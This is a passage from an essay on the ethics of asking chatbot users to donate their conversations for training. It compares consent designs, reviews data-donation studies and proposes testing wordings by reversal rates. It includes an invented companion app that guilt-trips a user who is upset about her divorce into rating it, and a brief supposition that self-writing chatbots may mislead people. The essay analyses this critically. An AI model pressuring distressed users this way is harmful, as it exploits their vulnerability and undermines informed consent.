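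Some projects let people donate only part of their data. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes a donation website called CANDOR, where people choose which platforms, kinds of data and dates to include. The site saves these choices so researchers can tell whether data is missing because the participant withheld it or for some other reason. In the study behind *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers explained the risks and then asked for explicit consent. Participants had to donate their conversations but could withhold other data, such as their ratings and uploaded files.

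*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used complete conversation histories from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Software in each participant's browser processed the history to remove names and contact details before upload. The researchers acknowledge that a combination of life events can still identify someone, so they won't publish the conversations. Other academics can apply to use part of the data for a stated purpose, but must agree not to use it commercially or try to identify anyone. The researchers recruited through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, so participants may have cared more about the payment than about helping science.

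These projects do better than most chatbot settings on facts and purpose, but they rely largely on researchers' own standards and their institutions' oversight. The EU planned a common rulebook for registered data altruism organisations. According to CMS's *The DGA is expected to spur on data altruism*, the rulebook was meant to ensure informed consent, the right to withdraw consent, and security. A draft of the Digital Omnibus treats the rulebook as unnecessary.

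### Four requests compared

The table applies the tests to four requests. The first is ChatGPT's training switch, "Improve the model for everyone". The second is ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, as it works for someone who has turned that switch off, with the hypothetical label "Help us improve" beside it.

In the third example, which is invented, a user has been telling a companion app about her divorce. When she says goodnight, the app replies, "I'm still learning, and I need your help. Please rate me before you go. Everyone here is counting on you." The buttons are "Help" and "Leave me like this".

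The last is the design school in Chicago that asked graduate students to donate their university calendars.

| Test | Training switch | Thumbs-up after opting out | Companion | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Passes for everyone's chats together | Passes if the company uses ratings this way | Fails | Passes |
| Gain | Unstated but widely assumed | Unstated but widely assumed | Hidden behind "I" | Stated |
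| Weight | Passes | Passes | Too heavy | Passes |
| Facts | Mentions training but not human readers | Fails | Fails | Mostly passes |
| Refusal | Easy once found, but on by default | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Moment | Passes | Usually passes | Fails | Some dependence on the school |
| Purpose | Broad, and past training can't be undone | Broad, and past training can't be undone | No stated limit | Research, but withdrawal may be difficult |

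The training switch has several faults, but none of them alone makes the request illegitimate. The request is reasonable only for people who open the settings page and read it.

The thumbs-up button does worse, though it looks more innocent, because one click can override a user's earlier refusal to allow training on her data. If the button carries no notice of this, it fails both the facts test and the refusal test. The button is far less of a problem for a user who has left training on.

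The companion's request fails almost every test. One rating won't noticeably change the companion, nobody is counting on her, and the refusal button is worded to blame her for leaving. The company also knows from the conversation that she is upset. Any one of these faults would make the request illegitimate.

The university did well, partly because each contribution mattered. Only about 80 to 100 students were eligible, so one calendar could add about 1% to the data. Participants spent an average of about 15 minutes exploring charts of the data before deciding. Chen and Pino also told students, in writing and in person, that their decision wouldn't affect their academic standing. Nine of the 24 refused, which suggests that refusing was a real option.

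Many students didn't know that the school's administration already had access to their calendars. A fair request would have to mention this, or students might think that refusing kept their calendars private. Withdrawal is also hard to offer for anonymised data, because if the anonymising works, nobody can tell which entries belong to a student who wants them deleted. A school could solve this by waiting a week before removing the names, so that students can withdraw during that time.

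### Rewriting the companion's request

The companion's plea can't pass with a few softer words, because both the speaker and the moment are wrong. The company should ask in its own name, at a later time, and not while the user is talking about her divorce. Suppose that it does use ratings to find harmful replies. It could show this notice:

> Would you like to rate a recent conversation? Ratings from many users help our staff find replies that upset people. We also use them to train new companions, which we sell. If you send a rating, staff may read the conversation, and we will keep it for up to a year. We won't use it for anything else. You can delete it at any time, but we can't remove it from companions we have already trained.

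The buttons would read "Choose a conversation", "No thanks" and "Don't ask again". The notice still gives a moral reason, and it is a good one if it's true. It explains that the help comes from many ratings together, and it briefly states what the company gains. A user who chooses a conversation about the weather gives up less privacy than one who sends her account of the divorce, and the company learns something from either.

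To fully meet the purpose test, the company would also have to report what it did with the ratings. It might publish a short list twice a year of the harmful replies it had found and fixed. If it had nothing to list, it would have to stop making the claim.

The new version would probably collect fewer ratings than the plea. The company might lose some useful information about harmful replies, but it could recover part of it in other ways, such as paying people to test the companion.

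### Christakis's ten recommendations

A well-worded notice doesn't help much if the settings behind it work differently from how it describes them. Most of Christakis's ten recommendations concern those settings. He describes the recommendations as a starting point that needs testing, and they don't limit the use of moral language.

Two of Christakis's proposals would make companies respect a user's refusal. The first is that users should be able to turn off training and keep their chat history, and that companies shouldn't store chats for longer because training is on. Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting fails this standard. The second is that companies should stop letting a feedback click override an opt-out, or at least show a notice that users can't miss before using the conversation for training.

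Five of them concern what users know:

- The interface should say that people may read some chats, and how long the company keeps those chats.
- Where feasible, the company should tell users when it sends a conversation for human review, or give them a log of the kinds of access.
- It should explain which teams and outside suppliers can read chats, and which get only edited or derived data.
- When a chatbot passes data to another service, it should tell the user at that moment and let her turn the sharing off.
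- The company should publish what it does to stop models from repeating users' words to other people, and how much risk remains.

Notices about human review could hamper some investigations by warning a fraudster that staff had noticed him. Delaying the notice might avoid this. Christakis also argues, citing a European data protection taskforce, that warning users not to type anything sensitive doesn't relieve a company of its duty to protect what they type. The facts test has the same limit, because a practice can be bad even when the company discloses it.

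Another recommendation is to separate training, safety work and product analysis in the settings, so that a request that appeals to safety could direct users to a switch that covers only safety. Christakis wants companies to work out which rules apply to advertising before they launch it, and to do without it if they can't protect privacy and trust.

His most ambitious proposal is "Sealed Mode", a clearly labelled part of a chatbot for especially sensitive subjects, beginning with health. The company would delete these conversations quickly and wouldn't train on them, use them for advertising or pick them at random for staff to read. With the user's permission, it could keep a separate health profile so the chatbot could remember an allergy, for example, without passing it to the rest of the service.

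People might use such a mode to hide abuse. Christakis would limit it to health and wellbeing, keep some automatic checks, such as for threats of self-harm, and allow human review only in exceptional cases. He points out that Apple and Meta already process some AI requests on systems designed to keep the companies from reading the content.

Sealed Mode would make a request for training data pointless in the conversations where it could do the most harm. But it would protect only people who chose it. Many users mention an illness or a death during a chat about something else, so a company would still need to apply the moment test everywhere.

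### No wording is neutral

Some critics will say that these tests assume a neutral way of asking, which doesn't exist. "Share" sounds friendlier than "Allow training", and even a chart influences the person reading it. Chen and Pino accept this about their own charts. They call their approach "neutrality-adjacent", meaning that they tried to present the data accurately while admitting that they had to frame it somehow. The Chartered Institute of Fundraising's *Asking for donations without pressuring donors* similarly notes that an approach that feels like undue pressure to one person may not bother another.

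The objection is right about tone, but most of the tests don't depend on tone. They concern matters such as whether staff may read a chat or whether one click undoes an earlier refusal. For comparison, the tests need only a plain version of the request that is accurate and blames nobody, though even this version may influence people a little. For borderline phrases such as "do your part", a company can measure how much the words change people's responses.

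### Strict rules could starve research

Medical researchers have better evidence for a different complaint, that careful consent procedures reduce participation and distort results. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of requests to reuse health records. An average of 84% of people agreed when researchers used opt-in, compared with 96.8% in the only study that used opt-out alone. These studies differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak.

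One study used both opt-in and opt-out consent to ask parents in South Australia whether researchers could link their children's vaccination and hospital records. Of the parents who had to opt in, 21% did, while 95.6% of those who had to opt out stayed in. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about three-quarters of parents would have ended up with whichever outcome required no action. The results therefore don't show that nearly all parents supported the research, or that most opposed it.

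The people who opt in also differ from those who don't. De Man and colleagues found that they were more likely to be male, well educated and well off. A medical program built from their records might work less well for poorer patients, so an opt-in rule meant to protect those patients could end up harming them. Similarly, if only enthusiasts shared their chats with an AI company, its systems might work less well for other users.

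Low participation is also a serious problem for data donation. According to *A Systematic Review on Willingness to Donate Social Media Data*, researchers underuse the method because few people are willing to take part. Participation was far higher for the Swiss referendum chatbot, even with its control panel, but its non-commercial setting probably helped.

The tests leave room for opt-out research if the public interest is strong enough. Under a Dutch code of conduct that de Man and colleagues describe, researchers may use health records without consent if asking would produce a low or skewed response that they couldn't correct for. The research must also be in the public interest, the patients must not have objected, and the researchers must protect the data. Public benefit and safeguards justify such a study, so the researchers don't need to describe patients who merely didn't object as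 generous donors.

A chatbot company would need to meet similar conditions before making the same argument. It would have to show that it needed the data for something the public would share in, not only for its next product. It could also correct a skewed sample by approaching people missing from it, such as speakers of a neglected language.

Some good studies would lose participants under these tests, and a few might not be possible. This is a reason to treat many failures as matters of degree, but not to allow false claims or overridden refusals, because people who discover that researchers misled them may also refuse the next request.

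### People who enjoy giving

Many people like to help, and a request gives them the chance. Economists call the pleasure of giving "warm glow", and some of the patients in Lausanne and donors in Chicago evidently felt it. A company that described its request as dryly as possible could needlessly deprive people of this pleasure.

A request can use warm language and still pass the tests. A company can thank people, describe someone whom shared chats helped, and tell contributors that they were part of it. But the pleasure contributors feel depends on what they believe they have done. A user who is pleased because she thinks she has protected thousands of children would probably feel foolish if she learned how little her chats had changed. An honest report six months later on what the chats did gives contributors a better reason to be pleased.

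Some people's enjoyment of a request also can't justify pressuring people who don't enjoy it. If a button with shaming wording leaves 100 people glad that they gave and 500 feeling insulted, the pleasure of the 100 doesn't make up for insulting the 500, especially when a plainly worded button would have pleased most of the 100 anyway.

### Testing a wording before using it

A developer can test a borderline wording by randomly showing users either a plain request or one with a moral appeal, and keeping the rest of the screen the same. The difference in agreement rates shows the size of the appeal's effect, but not whether it informed people or pressured them.

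Right after people answer the request, the developer asks a simple question about it, such as "Could our staff read chats that you share?" It then shows everyone the full facts, including what the company gains and how little one person's chats add, and asks them to choose again. Everyone has to pick an answer, and neither option is selected in advance. The reversal rate is the share of people who take back their agreement.

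In this invented example, 10,000 users see each wording. The second wording adds a true and relevant fact to the plain request, and the third adds "Do your part to make AI safer for everyone." For simplicity, suppose nobody who refused at first changes her mind.

| Wording | Agreed at first | Of these, understood the request | Reversal rate | Still agreed after full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
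| Plain | 3,000 | 80% | 10% | 2,700 |
| Relevant fact | 4,000 | 80% | 10% | 3,600 |
| "Do your part" | 5,000 | 50% | 44% | 2,800 |

"Do your part" produced 2,000 more agreements than the plain version, but that advantage fell to 100 after disclosure, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The relevant fact produced 1,000 extra agreements before disclosure and 900 after it, because it gave people a reason they still accepted once they knew everything else. A company that looked only at the first column of figures would miss this and choose "Do your part".

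The 10% reversal rate for the plain version suggests that even this request left out something that mattered to some people. The developer could find out what by revealing the facts one at a time. The facts that change the most answers belong beside the switch, and the rest can go on a help page, which would keep the notice short enough for people to read.

A low reversal rate doesn't prove that a request is fair. Some people stick to their first answer out of embarrassment or because they want to get back to work. The company could also write a reassuring disclosure that hardly anyone would react to, so an ethics committee or another outsider should write it. The reversal rate also doesn't measure the discomfort of people who refused both times. To measure that, the company could ask everyone how the request made them feel, or count how many people press "Don't ask again".

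Any cutoff for an acceptable reversal rate would be arbitrary, but publishing one before the experiment would keep a company from choosing a figure that suited the results. The company could, for example, decide to drop any appeal that loses more than half of its extra agreements after disclosure. It shouldn't test wordings it already knows to be false or insulting, since the people in the experiment are real users.

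This method works best for fixed text. A chatbot that writes its own requests may never use the same sentence twice, so the developer would have to compare chatbots that write their own requests with ones that can show only an approved notice. If the first group collected more ratings but had a much higher reversal rate, staff would need to read the conversations to see what those chatbots told people.
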